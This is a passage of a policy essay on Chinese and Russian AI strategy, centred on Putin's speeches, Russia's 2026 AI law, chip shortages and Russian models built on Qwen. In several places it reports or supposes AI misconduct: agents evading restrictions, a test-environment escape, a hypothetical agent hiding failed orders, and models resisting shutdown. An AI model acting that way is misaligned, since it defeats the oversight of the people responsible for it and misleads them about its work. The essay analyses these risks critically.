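Most leading Chinese developers still publish their models' weights, which supports the view that Beijing wants AI to spread. A government that expected AGI to bring decisive power would have little reason to let its companies give away their best work. This evidence is getting weaker, however. Officials have discussed limits on foreign access, and Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan does not stop laboratories such as Alibaba's from keeping their models closed.

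Releasing models openly also makes sense for a company that is behind. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it is rational to give the model away and compete on efficiency. A company without enough chips to serve the world loses little by letting others run its model on their own machines. If Chinese models took the lead and chips became plentiful, the same company might start charging for access, and officials might see more to protect. Today's open releases are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a model better than any American one.

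The chip shortage makes most of these tests harder to interpret. A government would favour efficient data centres, small models and useful applications if it cared mainly about the economy, but it would also settle for them if it wanted AGI and could not get the hardware. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

The two motives are easier to tell apart in a case from September 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large Chinese companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for their market. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would normally want every useful chip it could get. Beijing gave up some useful chips to create customers for Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that it ranks independence above immediate progress at the frontier. But Beijing may have had other reasons: the chip was weaker than those Nvidia sells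 elsewhere, officials may have feared hidden flaws, and a government planning for a long race might accept a slow start to escape American pressure later.

The evidence favours Costigan's view of what the state is organising now. Spreading AI has targets, subsidies and a place in nearly every part of the plan, while AGI is mentioned in only a few phrases. But Beijing has also kept open the option of pursuing AGI by funding chips, studying very large clusters and giving more freedom to companies whose leaders want AGI, so it could change course without starting from nothing.

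### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models still trail the best American ones, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in late September 2026. In a comparison that Xiaomi cited that month, the best Chinese open-weight model was Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, followed by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The gap is about 12 points, but the top Chinese score comes from the model's maker, and the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models.

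The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Both measures cover only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory in either country could have a better model that it has not released.

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models does not show whether China is racing to reach AGI. A shortage of chips could leave a country a year behind even if it were trying as hard as possible. Another country could stay close without that ambition, because its companies compete fiercely with one another and learn from published American research. They can also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which costs much less than building the originals did. A lag of seven months is about what we would expect if China were trying to get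 there first with too few chips, but also if it were content to come second and good at imitation.

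## How the Russian leadership describes the danger

Vladimir Putin has warned about AI since 2017, usually about the danger that foreigners might own the best systems and Russia would depend on them. Chinese leaders worry about several dangers, including dependence, but Putin's speeches have covered little besides dependence. The clearest exceptions came in October and November 2026, when he spoke briefly about AI systems that make their own decisions and try to get around the limits people set for them.

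### From ruling the world to relying on foreigners

Putin's best-known remark on AI comes from a lesson for schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, when he said that whoever led in the field would become "the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also reports remarks that people usually leave out. Putin said that AI brought "threats that are difficult to predict" and that a monopoly would be very undesirable. He promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. Meyer likens Putin's concerns to the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Elon Musk that a fast-improving AI could leave enormous power with its owner, or with the AI itself. The quoted remarks support only the comparison about owners, because Putin worried about who would own AI and did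 not explain what the unpredictable threats were.

In November 2023, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference, Putin said that the West must not be allowed to monopolise AI, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He complained that some Western search engines and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture, and Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that he also called the models "xenophobic". The complaint has some technical basis, because a model picks up the outlook of the texts it is trained on. But it has nothing to do with loss of control. Putin would worry just as much about a Western model that obeyed its makers perfectly, because he distrusts the makers.

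In December 2024 Putin said that a growing number of experts expected "strong" AI, meaning technologies that outdo humans in key activities (official transcript, President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). Scientists who fear loss of control usually start their argument from this prospect, but Putin went on to discuss faster scientific discovery and then what he called "worldview sovereignty". He argued that AI reflects the values, language and history of the people who build it, so Russia can determine its own future only if it creates such technologies itself. He told his audience that they had a duty to join the global race for strong AI as equals.

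Putin said in passing that humans set AI's underlying principles "at least for the time being". He or his speechwriter had evidently considered that machines might one day set them instead, but he didn't warn about it. He also proposed an international strategy session on AI's future, partly so that Russia could respond quickly to new risks, but named none.

A year later, Putin described the danger as "critical" dependence on foreign systems. NEI Magazine (2025) quotes him as calling this a matter of state, technological and "value" sovereignty, and Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports his warning that language models can influence the views of entire nations. Putin wanted national models "fully controlled by Russian specialists at all stages", including checks on the final product. His main concern was that Russians control the models, though an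 engineer worried about alignment might ask for similar controls. He added that some other countries had slowed their developers by trying to regulate AI, and that Russia should not repeat the mistake.

On 10 April 2026 he held a Kremlin meeting on AI, mainly about national defence. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that he wanted Russia to develop and train its foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, without relying on foreign code libraries. The worry was again dependence, which might now harm the armed forces as well.

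### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin gave a much fuller account of AI's dangers at Sberbank's conference in November 2026. He also took back his most famous line about the technology, from 2017. Pravda.ru (2026) quotes him as saying that the situation had since "changed dramatically", not that he had been wrong. He said that even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, because a country also had to reorganise its management, industry and social services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together.

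Putin's conclusion that owning the best model doesn't settle the matter is convenient for Russia, which is being outspent. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ* (2026) reports that he conceded in the same speech that some countries invest far more in AI. It would still be good news if he believed his conclusion, because he would have less reason to take dangerous shortcuts to come first.

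However, his views on monopoly are somewhat inconsistent. TASS, the state news agency, quotes him as predicting that AI would become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". Three years earlier he had warned of a Western monopoly, and he spent much of this speech on the harm that foreign owners of AI could do to Russia.

The table sorts the dangers in the speech by who or what does the harm.

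| Danger | Who or what does the harm | What Putin proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone abroad switches off a system that Russia relies on | Foreign suppliers | Russian foundation models |
| Foreign software secretly serves other interests | Foreign suppliers | Russian foundation models |
| Models teach Russians foreign values | Foreign developers | More digitised Russian archives to train on; Russian requirements for how models behave |
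| Cyberattacks that use AI | Attackers he did not identify | Stronger defences, without "excessive bans" |
| Staff put secrets and personal data into unapproved chatbots | Careless employees | Reorganise work around AI, since bans won't stop them |
| Huge computing centres never earn back their cost | Investors and lenders | Only that people take the risk into account |
| AI agents exceed or evade their limits | The agents themselves | A list of actions that require a person; liability insurance |

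In every row but the last, people cause the harm, through hostility, carelessness or bad judgment. Putin also expects AI agents to replace mid-level specialists in some fields. He doesn't seem to see this as much of a danger, because he wants AI to make up for Russia's shortage of workers.

He explained dependence in the most detail, probably because Russia has experienced it. According to Kommersant, he recalled that Russia's foreign "partners" had simply left and put the businesses that relied on them in a difficult position. He did not want others to be able to stop everything in the country by pressing a button. This differs from the fear of losing control of AI, which is that a machine will keep running when somebody tries to turn it off.

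Building Russian models would deal with the worry about foreign control, but not the worry that a model itself might misbehave. Suppose a factory replaces an American purchasing agent with one made by Sberbank. No foreign company could disconnect the new agent or use it to spy on the factory. But if its training rewarded it for completed orders, it might learn to hide the failed ones, just as an American agent might. Domestic ownership would still help if that happened, because Russian engineers could reach the servers and try to turn them off.

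Putin warned that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" passes them on to millions of people and shapes their thinking, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The mechanism he described is real, and people who ask a chatbot hundreds of questions may well absorb some of its assumptions without noticing. He wanted Russia to decide which values the models pass on, but didn't object to models shaping what people think.

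Putin said that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because so many of that month's cyberattacks had used AI. He argued that growing autonomy and the arrival of agents could make AI an even more powerful instrument "in human hands". This is an odd conclusion, since greater autonomy also leaves users with less to do. For most of the speech, he treated AI as a tool that becomes more dangerous as its users become more capable.

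### Agents that get round restrictions

The exception is a short passage on agents. TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined* quotes Putin as asking for limits on what agents can do without human oversight and participation. He then said agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were bypassing, or trying to bypass, certain restrictions. "We must keep all of this in mind," he added.

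This is the closest he came in the speech to describing a system that acts against the people responsible for it. His meaning is uncertain because he didn't say whose restrictions he meant. An agent that gets past a website's barriers to book its owner a cheap flight, for example, is still obeying its owner. But he had just been talking about limits on the agents' own authority, so the more natural interpretation is that he meant agents evading the people in charge of them.

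He had said something similar eight weeks earlier at the Valdai Club, an annual forum where he speaks to Russian and foreign experts on international affairs. The Prime news agency's *Путин предупредил о рисках использования ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was already a recorded case of AI making a decision itself, based on its own understanding of what was expedient. He said this applied to both civilian and military uses. He gave no details, so he could have meant a serious escape from a test environment, of the kind that China's Framework 3.0 had described two weeks before, or something as minor as a drone choosing its own route.

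Putin also gave his most vivid example of machine error at Valdai. RTVI's *«Нельзя превращаться в музей былого величия»* (2026) reports that he told the story of Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Petrov correctly suspected a fault. Putin said things might have turned out differently with AI in Petrov's place. The story is a good argument for keeping people in military decisions, but it's about an accident rather than a loss of control, because an AI with no aims of its own could start a war by acting on a faulty sensor reading.

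At the same forum, he warned of "digital totalitarianism", relaying experts' fears that somebody would use algorithms to make everyone alike. The danger again came from the people who set up the system rather than from the machines. Channel Five's *Путин: цифровой тоталитаризм будет тупиковым развитием* (2026) also reports him saying that researchers now study AI's social and humanitarian effects even more closely than its technical or economic ones. If that describes the advice he receives, he may hear more about culture than about how AI agents fail.

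Putin's statement about disobedient AI at AI Journey, Sberbank's conference, is better evidence of what he thinks than his statement at Valdai. At Valdai he had an international audience and a reason to sound responsible, much as Xi did in Shanghai. Life.ru's *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* (2026) reports that Putin called at Valdai for the world to agree on rules for AI in advance, because the technology moves fast and its effects are hard to foresee. At AI Journey he was addressing developers whose products he wants Russians to adopt, and calling those products cunning did not help promote them.

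Putin's remedies suggest that he hasn't thought the problem through. A rule that an agent must ask a person before acting works only if the agent obeys it, and he had just said that agents get round restrictions. Engineers would have to enforce the rule from outside, for example by never giving the agent the password for large payments. Putin may have assumed that they would, but he doesn't mention it in the published quotations.

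Putin also wanted insurance to cover agents' errors. Kommersant reports that it would cover both the developer and the company using the system, and that digital platforms, banks, business associations and Russia's AI industry alliance are to agree on rules and propose them to the government. Insurance suits errors like an agent ordering 10,000 bolts instead of 1,000, because insurers can estimate how often they happen, and higher premiums would push careless developers to improve. It is much less useful if an agent shuts down a region's electricity, because the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay. Putin seems to have been thinking mainly about commerce, since he introduced the subject by saying that agents already sign contracts and make payments, and he proposed new mechanisms for transactions that use AI.

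### What other Russians have said

Putin's understanding of AI must come largely from other people. In November 2025 his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the president does not use AI in his work (TASS, *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*). Before his December 2024 speech, Putin toured an exhibition of AI products with German Gref, the head of Sberbank, and he told the audience that colleagues had just briefed him on models' new ability to reason. Developers at such an exhibition have much more reason to show what their systems can do than to discuss how they fail.

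Gref's opening remarks that day are consistent with this. Putin had just spoken of machines that would surpass people. Gref thanked him for supporting the technology and turned to roads, schools, clinics and slow courts, the subjects citizens most often complained about to the president. A host introducing a showcase would probably do the same whatever he believed, so the remarks are weak evidence of Gref's private views.

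In the same speech, Putin praised three Russian AI researchers, Yevgeny Burnayev, Alexander Gasnikov and Ivan Oseledets, as examples of scientists developing advanced solutions. He did not connect them with any warning. Xi's lecturers included two professors who had written or spoken about AI's dangers, so it is easier to guess how he could have heard about the subject. Russia's Security Council may also have discussed such dangers, but it does most of its work in private.

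The strongest sign that some Russians had considered runaway AI is a national code of AI ethics that Sberbank, Yandex and other companies and institutions signed in October 2021, before any of these speeches. The code is voluntary, and most of it covers familiar principles like avoiding discrimination, telling people when they are dealing with a machine and keeping systems under human supervision. But one clause concerns "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. Under the clause, signatories should cooperate to find out how universal or "strong" AI might be created and to prevent the threats it could bring. The clause also puts the use of strong AI under state supervision.

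The clause does not explain how such a system might escape human control, and it sets no test or penalty. Still, it shows that people in the Russian AI industry, including at Sberbank, had thought of this possibility three years before Putin urged the bank's guests to join the race for strong AI. Either nobody stressed the danger to him, or he heard about it and thought the race mattered more.

### Does Moscow understand the danger and rank it low?

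On one reading, Putin understands loss of control but considers dependence on foreign technology more urgent. That would be sensible for a country behind the frontier. Foreign companies have already withdrawn from Russia, whereas an AI that nobody can stop does not yet exist and would probably be built elsewhere. If Russia slowed its own laboratories, American and Chinese ones would carry on. Putin's support for domestic models and his calls for international rules are therefore consistent with taking the danger seriously.

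The other reading is that Moscow has hardly engaged with the problem of AI agents evading their limits. Putin has described it in a few sentences, without explaining why an agent would do this or what would happen if it succeeded. When he eventually mentioned cunning agents, he proposed rules, which such agents might ignore, and insurance, which would pay out after the damage was done. By contrast, he raises foreign influence year after year, each time giving a cause, an example and a remedy.

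I find the second reading more convincing for the years up to 2025, and the first only slightly more plausible since then. The autumn 2026 statements show that somebody has told Putin about agents that evade restrictions, and that he thought this worth repeating to developers. He has now named the danger, which is one of the three degrees of understanding. Xi went a little further in Shanghai when he linked the danger to the speed of AI's progress. Putin has given no comparable explanation in his statements since 2017, and he has not offered to delay a Russian model or give up anything else because people might be unable to stop an AI system.

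Putin's demand that Russia set its own requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of foundation models could change this, because "behavior" might come to include whether a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown. But when he talks about how models behave, he usually means the answers they give Russians about Russia.

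## What Russia wants from AI and what it can build

Putin's demand that Russia set its own requirements for how AI models behave already has some backing in law. From 1 March 2027, a model can gain official status as "sovereign" or "national" only if it passes a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government wants Russian models to replace foreign ones in sensitive work, ease the labour shortage, strengthen the armed forces and sell abroad. But Russia's AI servers depend on American chips that sanctions bar the country from buying, and several of its best-known models began as Chinese ones.

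### From the 2019 strategy to 2036

In October 2019 the Kremlin published a national AI strategy with qualitative goals for 2024 and 2030. Two years later the government approved a federal project to carry it out. *National strategy*, a page on Russia's national AI portal, lists 24.1 billion roubles for the project from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, about $400 million in total at the 2021 exchange rate.

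Putin revised Russia's AI strategy by decree in February 2024. TASS reported that the decree made about 40 pages of changes and blamed restrictions by "unfriendly countries" for some of the new difficulties. The strategy's headline target is for AI to add a total of more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, according to TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI*. This will be hard to check, because someone has to decide how much of a factory's extra output to credit to AI.

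Putin quoted that target in November 2025, when he ordered a national plan for generative AI and a headquarters to direct the industry. The government's existing analytical centre for AI lacked the administrative power to manage the industry, as KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) explains. The presidential commission that Putin created in February 2026 has more power, since the defence minister and the FSB director sit on it.

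The plan has been slower to appear. In April 2026 Putin told the government to develop a national plan for deploying AI in every sector by 2030, according to RT's *Putin orders major AI project* (2026). Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that in November he proposed extending the strategy to 2036 and approving a "national action plan", and told the commission to prepare both. These may be successive stages of one effort, but Putin was still asking officials for a plan a year after his first order.

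### Why Moscow wants its own models

One reason is secrecy. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* recounts how the software entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin in December 2025 that Russian officials were using Western models for their daily work and would leak state secrets. Running a model on a Russian server would solve that problem, even if the model had been trained abroad. The demand that models reflect official values goes further, because it requires Russians to change what the model says. Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

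Russia also wants AI to ease its labour shortage. Vedomosti reports that Putin called AI a real chance for the country to overcome its demographic limits. He also expects it to force millions of people to change professions. Those people could fill vacant jobs, but an office clerk replaced by an AI agent would have to retrain before working as a welder in a factory.

Military strength is an aim in its own right. In April 2026 Putin said that Russia could guarantee its defence only with its own language models, according to TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*. The Security Council had discussed AI for defence in December 2025, and Sokolov writes that in the same month the Kremlin finalised an armaments programme for 2027–2036 that includes AI in systems from drones to nuclear forces. The proposed new end date for the AI strategy is also 2036, which may be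 a coincidence but would make it easier to plan the two together.

Russia also hopes to sell AI to friendly governments. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, says that some of them want models trained on local content that reflect their own traditions. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains But Excels at Traditional Values* quotes him as saying that the model would at first be slower and "in some areas not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but would match the buyer's values. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with a motive to choose an embarrassing quotation, but the admission makes commercial sense, because a government that wants a model to teach its own version of history may accept one that is weaker at mathematics.

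The international AI alliance that Putin announced in Astana on 28 May 2026 could help find such buyers. RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) describes a grouping of scientific, academic and business communities from several countries, which it does not name. Putin also proposed a high-level meeting in Russia in 2027 on building sovereign models together, linking computing and energy infrastructure, and adapting AI to local needs. The alliance looks much looser than China's treaty-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Russia has also joined.

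### What the AI law requires

The first draft of Russia's AI law covered the whole AI market, created a category of "trusted" models and divided liability among everyone involved. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the draft. Rosneft, the state oil company, doubted that sovereign and national models were feasible, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan* (2026). Legislators then dropped the trusted models and the detailed liability rules. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the reduced bill on 8 July 2026, and the official portal published the law, signed by Putin, on 26 July.

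The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September. They cover "large foundation models", which must have at least a billion parameters, suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The threshold is low enough to include models that run on a laptop. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for the two kinds of official status.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
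|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under majority Russian control | Same |
| Answers and stored data | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same |
| Values and legality | Official confirmation | Same |
| Who shapes the model | A Russian company at every stage | A Russian company sets its "essential characteristics", which the government is to list |
| Foreign components | None | Only under an open-source licence |
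| Training | The developer can repeat the whole process | No such condition |

Developers of either kind qualify for state support and may train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. The government can also reserve some uses for these models. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the explanatory note mainly refers to state information systems, but officials could later reserve more uses. Systems that already use other models by March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch, provided their data stays in Russia. Foreign models otherwise remain legal.

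The national category matters most in practice. A Russian company could download an open Chinese model, train it further, have its values approved and perhaps offer it to ministries as a national model, depending on the government's list of essential characteristics. Pepeliaev's conditions cover who owns the data centre but not who made the chips. The law therefore seems to accept a good deal of foreign technology, as long as Russians operate it.

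The law requires less on safety. Developers of sovereign and national models must secure them, write operating rules and keep enough documentation for others to assess the models' safety. Pepeliaev's summary mentions no test of whether a model can help with weapons, deceive its testers or resist shutdown. The law also defines models as working towards "objectives defined by a person", a common phrase in definitions of AI that leaves out the case in which a system pursues other objectives.

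Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the security software company InfoWatch, criticized the law for "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and cementing the dominance of Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest search company (bne IntelliNews, *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, 2026). Her company could gain from stricter security rules, but the law's text supports her complaint about safeguards.

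### Electricity, money and chips

Russian companies spend a small fraction of what American companies do on AI. bne IntelliNews puts all Russian companies' combined budgets for AI hardware at $1.5–2.5 billion, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $635–725 billion in 2026, about 250 to 480 times as much. The American figure includes things other than AI hardware, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

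Russia's data centres have a total capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. bne IntelliNews compares this with a single American site, xAI's campus near Memphis, which it says already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, was lower, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Both comparisons overstate Russia's AI capacity, because its total includes the ordinary data centres that run websites and banks.

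In a speech reported in RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), Putin described energy, especially large and small nuclear plants, as one of Russia's advantages, but acknowledged that shortages of electricity and grid capacity were holding AI back. A distant reactor cannot power a data centre that has no grid connection, and bne IntelliNews reports that utilities are refusing to connect new data centres around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work. Putin wants the state and private investors to share the cost of new data centres. Building them near power stations could help avoid the grid problem, but they would still need chips.

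Sanctions have blocked sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022, so companies have relied on smuggling. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov found from its datasheet that the machine uses Intel processors and can hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips. The company's founder had admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". The datasheet doesn't show how many H200s the company could get.

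That supply may be running out. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper cited by bne IntelliNews. The numbers are uncertain because smuggling leaves no public records, but a decline is plausible if, as bne IntelliNews reports, Nvidia can now detect which country a chip is in and block it.

Russia will not have a replacement soon. Its Baikal AI chips should arrive around 2029 or 2030, and under its industrial roadmap it hopes to master 28-nanometre manufacturing, a technology from 2011, by 2030. China could sell Russia some AI chips, but Chinese suppliers serve their own undersupplied market first, so Russian buyers may wait years.

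Russia is also short of skilled people. RFE/RL (2025) lists an exodus of technology workers among the causes of Russia's weakness in AI, along with sanctions and ideological restrictions. The loss is hard to measure, because figures for emigrating programmers would not show how many could train a large model. Putin says Russian researchers are among the world's most cited in AI, though citations reflect work from years ago, and even excellent researchers cannot run large experiments without enough chips.

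### How good the Russian models are

Russia's two main model families are Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's models, which include YandexGPT and Alice AI. Much of the evidence about their quality is old or comes from the companies themselves. HSE University's AI centre estimated in late 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. This is the most persuasive estimate, because the centre advises the government and has little reason to exaggerate the lag. However, it covers the whole field, and a company can shorten the lag of a single model by building on someone else's model.

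In *Import AI 417*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, examined the scores Sberbank published for its GigaChat models. The open-weight models did much worse than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, neither of which was new by then. On a programming test, the open model scored 0.378 and the closed GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.871, a jump Clark found improbably large. A much larger closed model could be far better, but a model also scores well if the test's answers were in its training data. Clark found GigaChat's results on a set of Russian-language tasks easier to believe.

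A Yandex source told TASS in May 2026 that the company's Alice AI LLM Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 56% of business tasks. That is a small lead over a model that OpenAI sells as a cheaper alternative to its best ones.

Ordinary Russians seem content with Yandex. In the first quarter of 2026, 67% of AI users used its Alice assistant, 29% used DeepSeek and 7% used ChatGPT (some presumably used several), according to a telecom company's data in www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). But Alice was already a familiar voice assistant and ChatGPT is hard to pay for from Russia, so Alice's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. Putin wants to help Russian products further by requiring phones to offer a choice of AI apps, including domestic ones.

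Businesses, however, also use foreign models, even on Yandex's own cloud platform. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's models handled only 54% of the text that customers processed there in the first half of 2026. Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5%, and an open OpenAI model 7.5%. Chinese models are cheap for their quality and easier to pay for than Western ones. Their use on the platform grew more than fivefold in a year, though some of that reflects growth in AI use overall, which rose 18-fold in under eight months on Cloud.ru, another platform.

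The Russian language used to give domestic developers some protection from foreign models. The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (January 2025) cited Sberbank's claim that Qwen's most popular open model was nearly unusable in Russian. Eighteen months later, Qwen was the second most used model family on Yandex's platform.

### Chinese models inside Russian ones

To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over a huge body of text, which takes most of the computing power. The developer can skip much of this work by starting with an open model's finished weights and training them further on Russian text.

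Yandex's technical documentation says that it did this with Qwen, and that starting Alice AI from Qwen's weights took about a tenth of the time. When Sberbank's head, German Gref, accused Yandex in July 2026 of merely fine-tuning Qwen, Yandex denied it, according to the Lithuanian newspaper Respublica. Both companies may be partly right, because "fine-tuning" usually means a light adjustment and Yandex describes a full training cycle, but the model still started from weights that Alibaba had trained. Gref was also criticizing his bank's main competitor.

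Novaya Gazeta Europe found in tests that models from the lender T-Bank, the telecom company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries are also built on Qwen. Sberbank's GigaChat was the exception, though even its developers said that DeepSeek's V3 had inspired it. Borrowing a design leaves Sberbank much less dependent than borrowing weights would, because it trains the model itself and could do so again. GigaChat is therefore the most plausible candidate for a sovereign model, though the newspaper found that it failed some fairly basic tasks.

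Putin's position allows for this borrowing. At the April 2026 meeting he asked for models with a "maximal level of sovereignty", in which Russian engineers manage every parameter, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He also said Russia should make effective use of open algorithms that developers in other countries share. This qualifies the report that he wanted to do without foreign code libraries.

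Using foreign model weights may bring safety problems. For instance, a Russian cloud that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model lacks the server filters that made the model less likely to resist shutdown in Concordia AI's tests. A values check, like China's content tests, would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Sovereignty without leadership

Gateway House, an Indian research institute, argues that the departure of Western companies made Russia more self-reliant in AI, when it should have destroyed the country's hopes for the technology. It points to GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Russian chip that imitates the brain. bne IntelliNews, by contrast, concludes that the new law inadvertently shows how little sovereign AI Russia has. The two assessments are partly about different things, because a state can operate AI that it could not have built.

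If the purpose is to stop foreigners from switching off Russia's AI, the policy makes sense even for a country that can't lead. Beijing could forbid Alibaba to publish any more models, since China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to future ones. Yandex would keep every copy of Qwen it already had, and its customers might notice nothing for months, but Russia would miss later versions. Chips are a worse weakness, because they wear out and Russia needs more of them every year just to keep up.

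Sovereignty also serves some of Moscow's aims better than others. To make a model reflect official values, Moscow needs only a Russian developer that can retrain it, and Yandex can do that whatever weights it started from. To protect secrets, Moscow needs Russian servers and careful staff. Sovereignty may even make it harder to ease the labour shortage, because companies short of workers want the cheapest good model, and Russian businesses increasingly find that in China. Forcing them to use a weaker Russian model would reduce output.

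The word "sovereign" is most like a slogan when officials use it to claim that Russia is among the leaders in AI. Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's information policy committee, said while presenting the law that three countries were in the AI race: China, the United States and Russia. Nothing in Russia's spending, chips or models supports that. The export plans are also doubtful, because a friendly government that wants a model with its own values can download Qwen for free and adapt it, as Yandex did. Sberbank would have to persuade that government to pay for Russian help, and Sberbank's main selling point may be that it is neither American nor Chinese.

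## The argument that authoritarian rulers will put political control before individual empowerment

Rulers and citizens may want different things from AI, so a model that suits the Kremlin may not suit the Russians who use it. Many people who fear a Chinese or Russian lead in AI base their argument on this difference. They expect a ruler who understands the technology well to use it to stay in power, even when this deprives his people of opportunities. In their argument, "political control" means a government's power over what people say, know and do, and "individual empowerment" means an increase in what people can learn, say, earn and decide without official permission.

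Political control and individual empowerment don't always conflict. A chatbot that tells a farmer what is wrong with his wheat empowers him and threatens nobody. If it also helps him find forty neighbours whose land the same official has seized, they could organise, which would threaten the ruler. The argument predicts that the ruler will block the help with organising, and will give up some of the help with wheat if he can't separate the two.

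### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers who face no real elections survive by preventing organised opposition.
2. AI makes it cheaper to watch, persuade and coerce people.
3. AI may reduce a ruler's need for willing workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. Courts, elections and a free press do not stand in his way.

The historian Yuval Harari points out in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had to fear their own subordinates. A ruler therefore has reason to watch his generals and ministers as closely as students. Opposition can also weaken without any police work. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* suggests that AI could replace some of people's contact with one another, which would make it harder for them to organise.

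A Russian case illustrates the claim about courts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

Cheap surveillance gives a ruler the means to repress people, and automation would give him less reason to hold back by making him less dependent on their work. The argument can therefore have some force today even if AI never replaces most workers.

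### Amodei, Harari and the loss of dependence

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that government repression is limited because police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse cruel orders. He thinks AI would remove that limit. He worries most about four tools: swarms of autonomous armed drones, surveillance of all electronic communication, personal AI agents that shape someone's opinions over years, and a strategic adviser that he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks a powerful system could go through billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright.

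He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and existing surveillance. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" there. He considers undemocratic countries that do not build frontier models a lesser danger, and by his reasoning these would probably include Russia. His argument assumes "powerful AI", by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies. His essay is mainly a forecast about such systems, so it is much weaker evidence about what a ruler can do with an ordinary chatbot and a network of cameras.

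Eight years earlier, Harari (2018) argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that people who lose their economic value may lose their political power too. Twentieth-century workers could use their economic importance to win political rights, but workers whom nobody needs would have nothing to bargain with. He also saw democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. The Soviet Union sent information to the centre, where nobody could process it fast enough, so it made far worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning might favour centralised systems instead, because algorithms improve with more data. For example, a government that ordered all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would gain an advantage in genetics over countries that respect privacy.

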